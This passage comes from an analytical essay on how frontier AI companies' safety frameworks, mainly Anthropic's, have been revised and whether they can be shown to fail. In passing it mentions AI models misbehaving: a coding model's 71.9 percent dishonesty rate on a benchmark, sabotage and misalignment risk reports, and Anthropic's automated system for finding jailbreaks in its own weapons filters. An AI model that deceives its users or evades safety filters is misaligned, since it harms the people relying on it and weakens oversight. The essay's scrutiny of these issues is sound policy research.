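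The scenarios also omit the case where Anthropic has one close competitor with poor safeguards. Anthropic is then neither clearly in the lead nor surrounded by careful companies, so neither duty to delay applies. Yet people worry most about this kind of race. Anthropic admits that the commitments are "necessarily high-level and limited" and that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. It adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, which describes what it did in November but does not bind it to do so again.

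OpenAI and Anthropic treat missing information about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI's competitor clause gives it no relief from its normal requirements until it has confirmed that a rival is careless. Anthropic, however, has no duty to delay under its appendix until it has good evidence that its rivals are behind or careful. OpenAI's clause is firmer on this point, although OpenAI's other route for taking rivals into account removes some of the advantage.

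Anthropic also decides whether a model counts as "highly capable", by concluding that the model has crossed the automated-research threshold. The lead scenario covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", and the company based its November determination partly on models it expected to build. Anthropic may therefore already meet the first half of the condition. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic meets the second half without knowing what other companies have in development.

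Unlike the others, the third scenario can only strengthen Anthropic's safeguards. A possible test of it came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced monitoring that samples every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes. According to Constantin, the system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20 percent to computing costs. The announcement is public, but to judge whether Anthropic now had to make a significant effort to match it, outsiders would also need to know how good Anthropic's own monitoring was and what the change would cost.

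Anthropic has stricter rules for arguing from marginal risk in a Risk Report. They apply if it determines that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with others. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, how this affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role", both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the report.

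Readers could check whether a report contained these four discussions. It would be harder to show that Anthropic had wrongly left them out, because the duty to include them depends on the company's own determination that industry-wide risk is high. The policy also doesn't specify who decides whether an argument played a major role. If a long report spent two pages comparing Anthropic with its rivals, one reader might think the comparison was a major reason for the decision and another might call it background. Even so, these rules are an improvement on simply letting the company consider competitors, since it has to show its reasoning once it admits to using the argument.

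### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic ties its duties to what its rivals do because it fears that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Google DeepMind similarly noted in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

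The argument is plausible, but whether it holds depends on the numbers. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are racing to build a dangerous kind of model. The chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if the careful company builds it first and 15 percent if the careless one does. All the figures here are invented.

| What the careful company does | Chance it is first | Risk if it is first | Overall risk |
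|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 60% | 5% | 9.0% |
| Pauses for a few weeks | 55% | 3% | 8.4% |
| Pauses for a year | 30% | 2% | 11.1% |

In this example, the long pause makes the world more dangerous, but the short one makes it safer. The argument is therefore a better excuse for refusing an open-ended halt than a delay of a few weeks. It is also a weak reason for relaxing safeguards that hardly slow a company down, such as better filters. To justify relaxing those, a company would need OpenAI's separate argument that safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another.

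Events in 2026 offer a limited test. OpenAI slowed down in August without waiting for a general agreement among developers, writing that it wanted "to take the time necessary" to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. It also accepted new monitoring that would lengthen a ten-week computing run to about twelve weeks on the same machines. It still released Astra in early September, which it called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

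A leading company could evidently slow down partially for a short time and remain a leading company. This counts against any claim that a company that slows down alone always drops out of the race, but Anthropic's claim is about pauses long enough for others to set the pace. In its July policy, Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". Its own pause of 30 November is too recent to test the claim.

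The invented example also leaves out the effect of a pause on other people. If other developers followed, or a government stepped in, even a long pause might reduce the risk. The company's reason for stopping could also matter a lot. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* contains the argument that Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but not on the grounds that its old policy requires it. A company that stopped for that reason would look as if it had accidentally sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold others back. On this view, a voluntary pause may persuade people better than one required by the company's rules. That is an argument against automatic halts, but it gives no reason to think that leaders will choose to halt when they should.

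Any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the argument against pausing alone. If two companies each think the other careless, both will carry on, and each will cite the other as the reason, possibly in good faith. To make the argument refutable, a company could state in advance how far it would have to fall behind before it lost its influence, and which of its rivals' safeguards it considered inadequate. Anthropic's required comparison with competitors could include both statements, but the policy does not ask for the first.

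### A study that found no guarantees

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much OpenAI's framework leaves open in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for its users. For instance, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents entry.

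They applied this approach to OpenAI's text, asking what it does for three actors: the company's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. The strongest labels on their scale are "demand" and "refuse", for requirements and prohibitions that nobody can work around. The weaker labels are "request", "encourage", "discourage" and "allow". They separately compared the dangers OpenAI evaluates with 24 categories of AI risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository.

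"The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices" finds that the framework requests evaluations for a small minority of risks and does not demand any. On the paper's reading, the framework also encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities and allows OpenAI's chief executive to release more dangerous ones. The paper concludes that the framework guarantees no measure to reduce risk.

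The evidence about decision rights is the best part of the study. Coggins and colleagues collected the clauses that let leadership appoint the group, fund its work, reject its advice and act without it, along with a request that the group keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible". These provisions are specific to this text, and OpenAI could change any of them.

Other parts of the objection are weaker. Coggins and colleagues count 21 of the 24 categories as low priorities for OpenAI, but these include unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a policy on catastrophes can reasonably leave to other rules. A narrower version of the objection, which Mowshowitz also makes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, is more convincing. OpenAI's strictest rules cover only dangers it can name and measure, so they can miss real dangers that no one yet knows how to measure.

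The finding about Medium models is based on OpenAI dropping the labels "low" and "medium", which the company said had played no operational part in its work. OpenAI stopped regulating these levels when it stopped mentioning them, so "allow" would describe the change better than "encourage".

Coggins and colleagues base their main conclusion partly on an argument that would apply to any framework. They write that OpenAI's framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and so cannot demand anything. But a strict and precise framework would also be a file, and so would the text of a law, so the argument is not evidence about how OpenAI's framework was written. Whether someone enforces the text would make a difference, and they acknowledge that they did not systematically study how it interacts with regulation.

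They also apply the argument inconsistently. They find that the framework denies the Safety Advisory Group any power to block leadership's decisions. But if the document is too weak to require an evaluation, it should also be too weak to deny the group a veto.

One piece of the study's evidence about independence was out of date. The study describes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a current co-leader of the board's safety committee, based on OpenAI's 2024 announcement forming the committee. OpenAI reorganized the committee in September of that year, and Altman left it.

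Coggins and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It covers one framework and three actors, and they report no check on whether other readers would assign the same labels. Such a check would be useful because the findings depend heavily on whether a passage is labelled a "request" or a "demand". The study gives good reasons to distrust OpenAI's decision structure, but it does not establish that the text rules nothing out.

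### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for good risk management. Anthropic came first with 35 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52 percent.

The last figure shows that companies could improve a lot just by copying each other, so they cannot blame all the gaps on immature science. But nearly half of the available marks are for things that no company in the study did fully, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether those things are impossible, expensive or merely unpopular.

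The total scores also depend on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose one framework scores 80 percent for describing risks and 20 percent for firm commitments, and another does the reverse. With equal weights, both get 50 percent. If descriptions count three times as much as commitments, the first gets 65 percent and the second gets 35. The study's 35 percent score for Anthropic applies to a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. A score for a document also cannot show whether the company follows it.

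A high score for risk management may not mean that a framework is easy to refute. Some criteria, such as setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk, would make a framework easier to refute, but others could reward a thorough description of a process that commits the company to nothing.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. The revised framework contains much more detail, including an appendix with 13 possible safeguards against malicious users and 8 ways to test them. But OpenAI warns that these examples are illustrative and not a definitive list of what it will do, so it could leave out any one of them without breaking a promise.

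The next table gives hand-coded scores for this appendix and two other clauses. A clause gets one point if we can describe an action that would clearly break it, one if people outside the company could judge whether that had happened, and one if they would probably find out.

| Clause | Amount of detail | Would some action clearly break it? | Could outsiders judge? | Would they find out? | Points |
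|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's examples of safeguards against malicious users | 13 safeguards, 8 ways to test them | No | No | No | 0 |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | 4 conditions | Yes: formally lowering a requirement without acknowledging it | Only in part | Probably not | 1 |
| Anthropic's duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months | 1 requirement | Yes: missing the date | Yes | Yes | 3 |

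Among these three clauses, the more detailed ones are less refutable. Three hand-picked clauses can't establish how common this pattern is, and another reader might give the competitor clause two points, but they do show that detail is a poor substitute for refutability. The points also don't measure a clause's value. A company could publish a worthless Risk Report exactly on time, and OpenAI's list could help its engineers even though nobody can hold the company to it.

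Researchers could measure refutability more directly by inventing incidents and asking several people who have read a framework whether each one breaches it. A company might, for example, release a model against its advisory group's recommendation, or weaken a safeguard after a rival's launch. If careful readers disagreed about most of the incidents, the framework would leave a great deal open, even if it satisfied many criteria.

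## Rewriting the framework: learning or retreat?

A company that finds a strict clause inconvenient can change the text instead of reading it loosely. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some revision is unavoidable because the field moves so fast. The ad hoc test, which is whether a new text gives people anything further to check, helps to separate learning from retreat.

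### Who may change the text, and when

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives who must follow a rule can also initiate changes to it, although Anthropic's board has to approve the changes.

Anthropic lists every version on its policy page with a short explanation, and has promised to log future changes both there and in the policy itself. For five of the eight revisions it also provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked. Version 3.0, the largest revision, has no redline, perhaps because nearly all of the text changed. Still, this is a good record by Popper's rule against changing definitions silently.

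However, the public gets no time to object before a change takes effect. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, the day it took effect, and the log shows no waiting period for any other version. Anthropic can therefore change a duty just before it would apply. Fifty-two days before it released its first model with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations, which would have come due at roughly the time of the release. Eight days before the release, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. In February 2026, it removed a threshold for AI research two weeks after saying that it could hardly rule out that its models had crossed that threshold.

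Changing a requirement just before a deadline doesn't prove bad faith. Engineers often find out what a requirement means only when they try to meet it, so honest corrections will also cluster then. The more important question is whether Anthropic could have met the old wording. If it couldn't, the change spared it a delay or a breach, but outsiders can't find out. Thirty days' notice of the change would have kept the old security standard in force on the day of the release, and everyone could then have asked whether the company met it.

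Anthropic's policy page was updated on 2 December 2026, two days after the company announced its pause in releasing advanced models. The page still lists version 3.4, from July, as the current policy, so the update did not make the pause a requirement. Amodei wrote in November that the company had taken several voluntary steps that "we hope to formalize over time". Until the company formalizes them, it can reverse them without amending the policy.

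### Anthropic's policy as a series

Four changes since 2023 matter most for whether Anthropic's policy can be shown to fail.

| Change | What Anthropic removed | Checkable content it added | Reason it gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Tests specified in advance | A duty to make the case that a model is far from a threshold | The first year had shown a need for flexibility | In May 2025, it could not make the case for Claude Opus 4 and added safeguards |
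| March 2025 (2.1) | The promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance | A new weapons threshold, a research threshold split in two, and a duty to reconsider thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards | Safeguards for much later models were hard to specify (explained in 2026) | It "ruled out" that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, which it had not publicly defined |
| May 2025 (2.2) | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | None | It called the revision "minor" | It activated ASL-3 eight days later |
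| February 2026 (3.0) | The commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Risk Reports and a Roadmap of dated goals | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone | It published two Risk Reports and met several of the goals |

Anthropic's 2023 policy specified placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model could work on its own, and within a year the company had tests that it thought were better. This makes the October 2024 change look less like a retreat, even though Popper asked for tests named in advance. If a company keeps using an outdated test, people can easily check whether it follows its policy, but they learn little about its models.

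Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold to go without stronger safeguards. The company could now fail to make that case. In May 2025 it could no longer make it for Claude Opus 4, so it put the safeguards in place. Nobody can say whether the old tests would have led to the same result, but the company could not have avoided the new rule's consequence without giving a public argument. In Lakatos's terms, the change was progressive because it added content that events later bore out.

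The same version also contained a clear retreat. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's first competitor clause changed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, a condition that an ordinary careless rival would meet.

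A smaller change in version 2.0 is harder to classify. The old policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, and the new policy extended the interval to six months, which is still a fixed deadline. The company said that the extra days had produced better tests and that it wanted to avoid rushed ones. That is a sensible reason, but because the change followed a missed deadline, people can reasonably wonder whether Anthropic came up with the reason afterward.

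In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to work out how to recognize the next level of danger by the time it had models at the current one. Keeping the promise would have meant writing the criteria before the company had a valuable product that might fail them. Version 2.1 did describe some higher thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs, so Anthropic met part of the old promise. The missing part mattered in May, when the company announced that Opus 4 did not need a level of safeguards that it had not publicly defined.

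Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined because it was difficult to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. This explanation is plausible for safeguards but less convincing for evaluations, since a company that cannot describe a test for the next level will also have trouble showing that a model has not reached it.

The May 2025 change is the clearest retreat of the four. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled people inside the company who work for a foreign government. The change excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. If a skilled engineer at the company with no ties to any government had stolen a model's weights, the theft would have counted against the old standard but not the new one. The change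 resembles monster-barring, except that Anthropic excluded the case before anyone had produced an example of it.

Even here, critics can't show that the change was fully ad hoc. An ad hoc change removes a conflict with the evidence, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its security fell short of the old wording. Anthropic returned to the subject in February 2026, nine months after the change, when it set a goal of using AI to search records of its development work for worrying behavior by insiders, both human and AI. Anthropic can miss this goal without breaking its policy.

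### What version 3.0 gave up

The October 2024 policy opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe until Anthropic had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with the same sentence. This commitment was the nearest thing the policy had to a hard core. Anthropic kept it while changing the thresholds, intervals and footnotes around it, much as Newtonian astronomers adjusted their assumptions about planets and telescopes.

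Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the hard core of the earlier versions. By Lakatos's definition, people who give up the hard core have left their research program and started another. Version 3.0 is therefore probably better described as a new program, based on disclosure rather than restraint, although Anthropic presented it as the third version of one policy. The old program would have failed if Anthropic had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, whereas the new one fails most clearly if Anthropic conceals how dangerous its models are.

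The old policy also required Anthropic, at a higher level, to protect model weights against theft by states. The rewrite made this a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of dangers without explanation. It also dropped a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required the company to publish an affirmative case on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals of its own.

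That last removal had the most awkward timing. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. On 24 February, it removed the threshold, so later models could no longer trigger the work it required. Anthropic still did some of that work. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 with the 10 February determination, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it continued such work in its Risk Reports.

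Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds were more ambiguous than expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not call them safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards required at the higher levels. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which describes its own top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

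Anthropic also considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply with them. To its credit, it rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy, and instead retreated openly, which let people argue about the change. Quietly weakening the definitions would have been one of the stratagems Popper described, and probably the hardest for outsiders to detect.

### The dispute over version 3.0

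Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that many people saw the changes as a sad necessity but that he was "affirmatively excited" about them. He thought the old policy had done some things well but also had perverse effects, which would have grown as models became more capable. He did not think either policy could keep the risks low.

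Williams and Freund describe the main perverse effect. If declaring a threshold crossed means very expensive safeguards or even a pause, a company has a reason not to declare it. Suppose a company that hides a crossing has a 10 percent chance of being found out, and would then lose 100 units of reputation. Its average loss from hiding a crossing is 10 units. If declaring the crossing means a pause that is as bad for the company as losing 50 units, a purely self-interested company will stay silent even when it is certain the threshold has been crossed. If declaring it only means writing a report, which is as bad as losing 5 units, the company will declare the crossing once it is more than 50 percent sure.

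The November determination fits this argument. Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold when hardly anything followed automatically from doing so. Under the old policy, it might have looked much harder for reasons to wait. But a declaration with few consequences also achieves less. On the same figures, another possible remedy is to increase the expected penalty for hiding a crossing. If outsiders had a 90 percent chance of discovering a hidden crossing, hiding it would carry an expected loss of 90 units, and the company would declare a crossing once it was about 56 percent sure, even if the declaration had serious consequences. Version 3.0 mostly makes honesty easier by reducing the consequences of declaring a crossing. Its reporting duties also make hiding somewhat harder, but nothing in Karnofsky's argument shows that Anthropic had to give up restraint to add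 them.

Williams and Freund reached a mixed verdict. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on closer reading. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and actually pause, keep it and use the competitor clause to get out of it, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option to a promise the company would not have kept.

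This is persuasive as a choice among the three, but Anthropic had other options. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability level. Neither promise would have depended on rivals, and each could have been checked against a single fact. Anthropic made few commitments of this kind, and its honesty about other commitments that it couldn't keep does not explain why.

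They also worried that other companies would copy the retreat and leave out the reports and goals that came with it.

Mowshowitz was much harsher, accusing Anthropic of breaking promises that other people had relied on. He concluded that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" left on releasing models. He summarized the new standard as Anthropic promising to make a good argument and also deciding what counts as one.

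Anthropic did not breach its written policy by withdrawing the commitment through the proper procedure. The policy always allowed for revision, and since 2024 a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if rivals were careless. But many people had understood the commitment to be firmer. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter complained that Anthropic employees, in conversations over several years, had said at most that the company would revise its policy as it learned more, and never that it was bound only if everyone else was. The commenter had no complaint about Karnofsky, who had earlier suggested in public that such commitments should lapse if a less careful developer was about to pull ahead.

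Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. This is a motte and bailey, in which someone promotes a strong claim but retreats to a weaker one when challenged. The policy's opening sentence was the strong claim, which the company could use to recruit staff and reassure the public, and the footnote was the weaker one. A defender can't fairly cite the footnote to show that Anthropic gave up little in 2026 while also crediting the company with the trust that the opening sentence earned it before then.

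The critics face a similar difficulty, because if the old commitment had as many loopholes as they often said, Anthropic can't have given up much by dropping it. Williams and Freund are consistent on this point. They were less worried than others about losing the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

One critic, Mowshowitz, had doubted that the new Risk Reports would be worth much. After reading the August report, Mowshowitz wrote, "It turns out I was wrong", because Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose. The report could have confirmed the doubts by adding nothing of substance, but it did not.

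### Goals with dates on them

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap's goals aren't binding, but most have dates, and for many the company states how confident it is of meeting them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* archive preserves the original wording of goals the company has finished or changed, so readers can compare what it planned with what it later said it had done.

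| Goal, as set in February 2026 | Target | Stated confidence | Anthropic's own grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed, recorded on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on retaining customer data | 1 April 2026 | High | Report finished on 29 March |
| Publish a set of policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None given | Completed, recorded on 8 July |
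| Check that Claude's training and behavior fit its constitution, a public statement of how Anthropic wants it to behave | 1 October 2026 | Moderate to high | Retired on 19 October |
| Find ways around its own filters at least as well as outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed on 6 October |

The last goal is the best example of new content in the series. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks for the filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. In February, it said it would develop an internal method at least as good as all of these people combined, and would judge this by comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic could easily have missed this goal, which it called a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict.

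Anthropic then built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from the outside program, against three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had taken weeks to months. The comparisons are not independent, because each question was used three times. But even if each question counts as only one trial, an evenly matched system would come out ahead on all eight only about 1 time in 256.

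The result leaves a gap because Anthropic's goal was to match the *collective* abilities of the participants, but it compared its system with the best single submission on each question. If a hundred people each found a different weakness, a system could beat the best submission on every question and still miss most of those weaknesses. Anthropic judged that its findings were more substantial in aggregate, "which is the test we set", and said that it would publish more detail. Until it does, outsiders can't check that judgment. Anthropic also chose the eight questions and the scoring after setting the goal. It would have been better to fix these in February as well.

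The other goals show how a company can openly make a target easier to meet. One security project was a small-scale mock-up of Anthropic's research systems under extreme security, with its first phase due on 15 May. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September to free people for a broader security goal. In October, it reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", although it had not focused on the physical security controls mentioned in the goal. It had also promised a prototype of "provable inference", a way to prove that an output came from a particular set of model weights. It built a prototype that checks this, then renamed the aim "inference verification" because the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

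By Popper's rules, the result should be reassessed because of the new name. Checking where an output came from may be enough for security, but it achieves less than proving where it came from. Readers can see the difference only because Anthropic kept the old wording.

The project on extreme security also led Anthropic to revise a pessimistic view. In May, the company was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it was planning to run finished models in isolated environments in the near future. The plan covers only part of the company's work, but this is the kind of revision Anthropic hoped the Roadmap would prompt.

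The goal on Claude's constitution had the least clear outcome. Anthropic had planned to check its training data regularly and to search thoroughly for flaws in its own arguments about alignment. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. It tested its arguments "though not as extensively as we had intended". Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal to think about which goals work best for alignment. Anthropic described all this candidly, but it called the goal "retired" rather than "met" or "missed". Companies can therefore drop a partly missed goal without recording a miss, which leaves readers to judge the result themselves.

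Some goals are written so that Anthropic can fail them only by saying nothing. After the report on customer data, it promised that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't doing so. It did the latter. Another goal is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a policy framework on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to.

Anthropic also made a broader forecast that readers can now check. It expected to have accomplished most of its goals by the time AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. When it declared in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, it had completed two of its five groups of goals, the security projects and the policy proposals. The third group was half finished, since the system for finding jailbreaks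 worked but the one for investigating attacks automatically was not due until January. The fourth, full records of its AI development, was also due in January, and Anthropic had retired the fifth, the alignment goal, three weeks before the declaration. It had therefore not accomplished most of its goals. Anthropic could reasonably reply that its declaration rested on future models and that the moment in its forecast hasn't arrived yet, but that reply will no longer hold once those models arrive.

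This matters more than a missed forecast usually would because, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals at the automated-research threshold. The company can change those goals, and therefore what it has committed to do, without amending its policy, as it did in October.

Anthropic writes that it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". This is close to the distinction between learning and retreat, which would be easier to apply if the company labelled each change as one or the other. Both goals in which Anthropic had high confidence succeeded. Of the two in which it had moderate confidence in at least some parts, one succeeded and one ended between success and failure. Four results are too few to judge its forecasting. If Anthropic gave a percentage for every goal, readers could check after 20 or 30 goals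 whether about nine in ten of those rated at 90 percent had succeeded.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model from Low to Critical after taking safeguards into account. It could release only models that scored Medium or lower, and further develop only those that scored High or lower. In the 2025 rewrite, OpenAI judged a model's abilities and its safeguards separately. This was an improvement, because under the old scheme a disappointing safeguard and a weak model could produce the same score. OpenAI also introduced Safeguards Reports with a target for each safeguard.

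But outsiders can check few of these additions, because OpenAI does not publish the targets in its framework. The losses were easier to see. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked dangers, and the competitor clause gave the company a new way to lower its requirements. The rewrite may have improved OpenAI's internal decisions while leaving the public with less to hold it to. That would explain why the newsletter AI Lab Watch called the new version clearly better but still not much of a commitment. OpenAI's next rewrite, announced in August 2026, will show whether the company turns what it learned from Astra into requirements that others can check.

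In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a capability level for models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale. The new level is as hard to measure as the others. But if Google DeepMind determines that a model lacks this ability, others can now contradict that determination by showing that the model has it. OpenAI's reason for moving persuasion elsewhere can't have been that such a threshold was impossible to write, though OpenAI may still be right that other policies handle the problem better.

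### Progressive, degenerating or mixed?

Lakatos's demanding test requires every version to add something new and some of the additions to succeed. Anthropic's series fails it because of May 2025 alone, when the company narrowed a standard and added nothing. It is fairer to judge disclosure and restraint separately. The series has been progressive on disclosure. Anthropic now publishes far more about its risks and plans than it did in 2023, and some of what it published has gone against its interests or turned out better than critics predicted. The series has mostly degenerated on restraint, meaning what the company may not train or release. Since October 2024, almost every important change to those rules has given Anthropic more freedom.

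The later 2026 revisions show the same division on a smaller scale. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. In July, it began marking redactions in its public Risk Reports, but it stopped sharing the full text with all regular-clearance staff and promised only that at least 200 employees would see it. None of the four revisions after version 3.0 added a condition under which the company must not release a model.

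People who think the old commitment to pause was never real will see the whole series of revisions as progress, because Anthropic replaced an empty promise with reports that people can read. Those who think Anthropic would have kept the commitment, or that the fear of publicly breaking it made the company more careful, will see a serious loss that reporting can't make up for. The record doesn't show which view is right, because Anthropic withdrew the commitment before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. The best available evidence is the ASL-3 episode, in which Anthropic says it developed stronger filters to comply with the old policy. This suggests that binding rules did change the company's behavior when complying wasn't too burdensome.

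The new program can be reassessed as the deadlines in the Roadmap pass. A policy proposal on outside evaluators is due on 15 December 2026, and automated investigation of attacks and full records of AI development are due on 1 January 2027. A large set of security improvements is due on 1 July 2027, although Anthropic promises only a "strong majority" of a list that it has partly redacted. The disclosure program will deserve more trust if Anthropic meets these goals as written or plainly records the ones it misses. Retiring or renaming them as they fall due would repeat what Anthropic did with its thresholds.

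## Failures admitted, alleged and observed

There are several cases in which a company broke or allegedly broke its safety framework, so some events can count against one. The cases differ a lot in how well established they are and in how much they matter for safety.

### Missed dates and a missed number

The clearest admission comes from Anthropic. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reviews the policy's first year and reports "a small number of instances" in which the company had not met the full letter of its requirements. In one, it finished a round of evaluations three days late. In another, it had been unclear about how and where to record changes to the placeholder tests in the 2023 policy.

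Anthropic also found that it might have tested some models too weakly. Standard techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, could have produced slightly higher scores. This is more serious than a late test, because a low score supports the determination that a model is below a threshold, and that determination could have been wrong. Anthropic concluded that it wasn't, since the models were still "sufficiently far from the thresholds". Dates are enough to confirm that a test was three days late, but Anthropic had to judge how much better the models might have done, and readers had to trust that judgment.

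xAI missed a more public deadline. At the Seoul summit, it had promised to publish a framework with risk thresholds and matching safeguards. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI's draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders and that a more complete version followed in August, six months late. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that often accuses AI companies of breaking their commitments, but in this case anyone can compare the dates.

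According to Gallagher, a week after publishing the August version, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent on MASK, above the framework's 50 percent limit. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to coding models. Unless the framework already contained that exception, xAI was monster-barring, because it excluded a case only once the case conflicted with the rule. The exception is also hard to defend. Coding models often act on their own for long stretches, so losing control of one is arguably more dangerous than losing control of a chatbot.

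xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily move a score by a point or two, so this model complied with the rule by a margin too small to mean much.

### A dispute about the facts

Google DeepMind's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Longer reasoning may explain some of the gap, but most readers would call the increase material.

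The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further evaluations had shown the launch to be safe. Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model from the start.

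If Google tested the new model before releasing it, it met its duty to evaluate and at worst published the results late. If it relied on results from the older model, it broke that duty. Google's two answers seem somewhat inconsistent, because if it could rely on its existing evaluations it didn't need more, though it might have run them anyway out of caution. Only Google has the records that would show what it did. The clause is fairly clear, but that doesn't help outsiders who can't find out which model they are using.

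### "In conjunction with"

OpenAI published most of the relevant facts in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the two sides disagree about what the company's framework means. OpenAI released this coding model on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model to get that label. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the indicative scores on all three cybersecurity tests. OpenAI was therefore "activating the associated safeguards".

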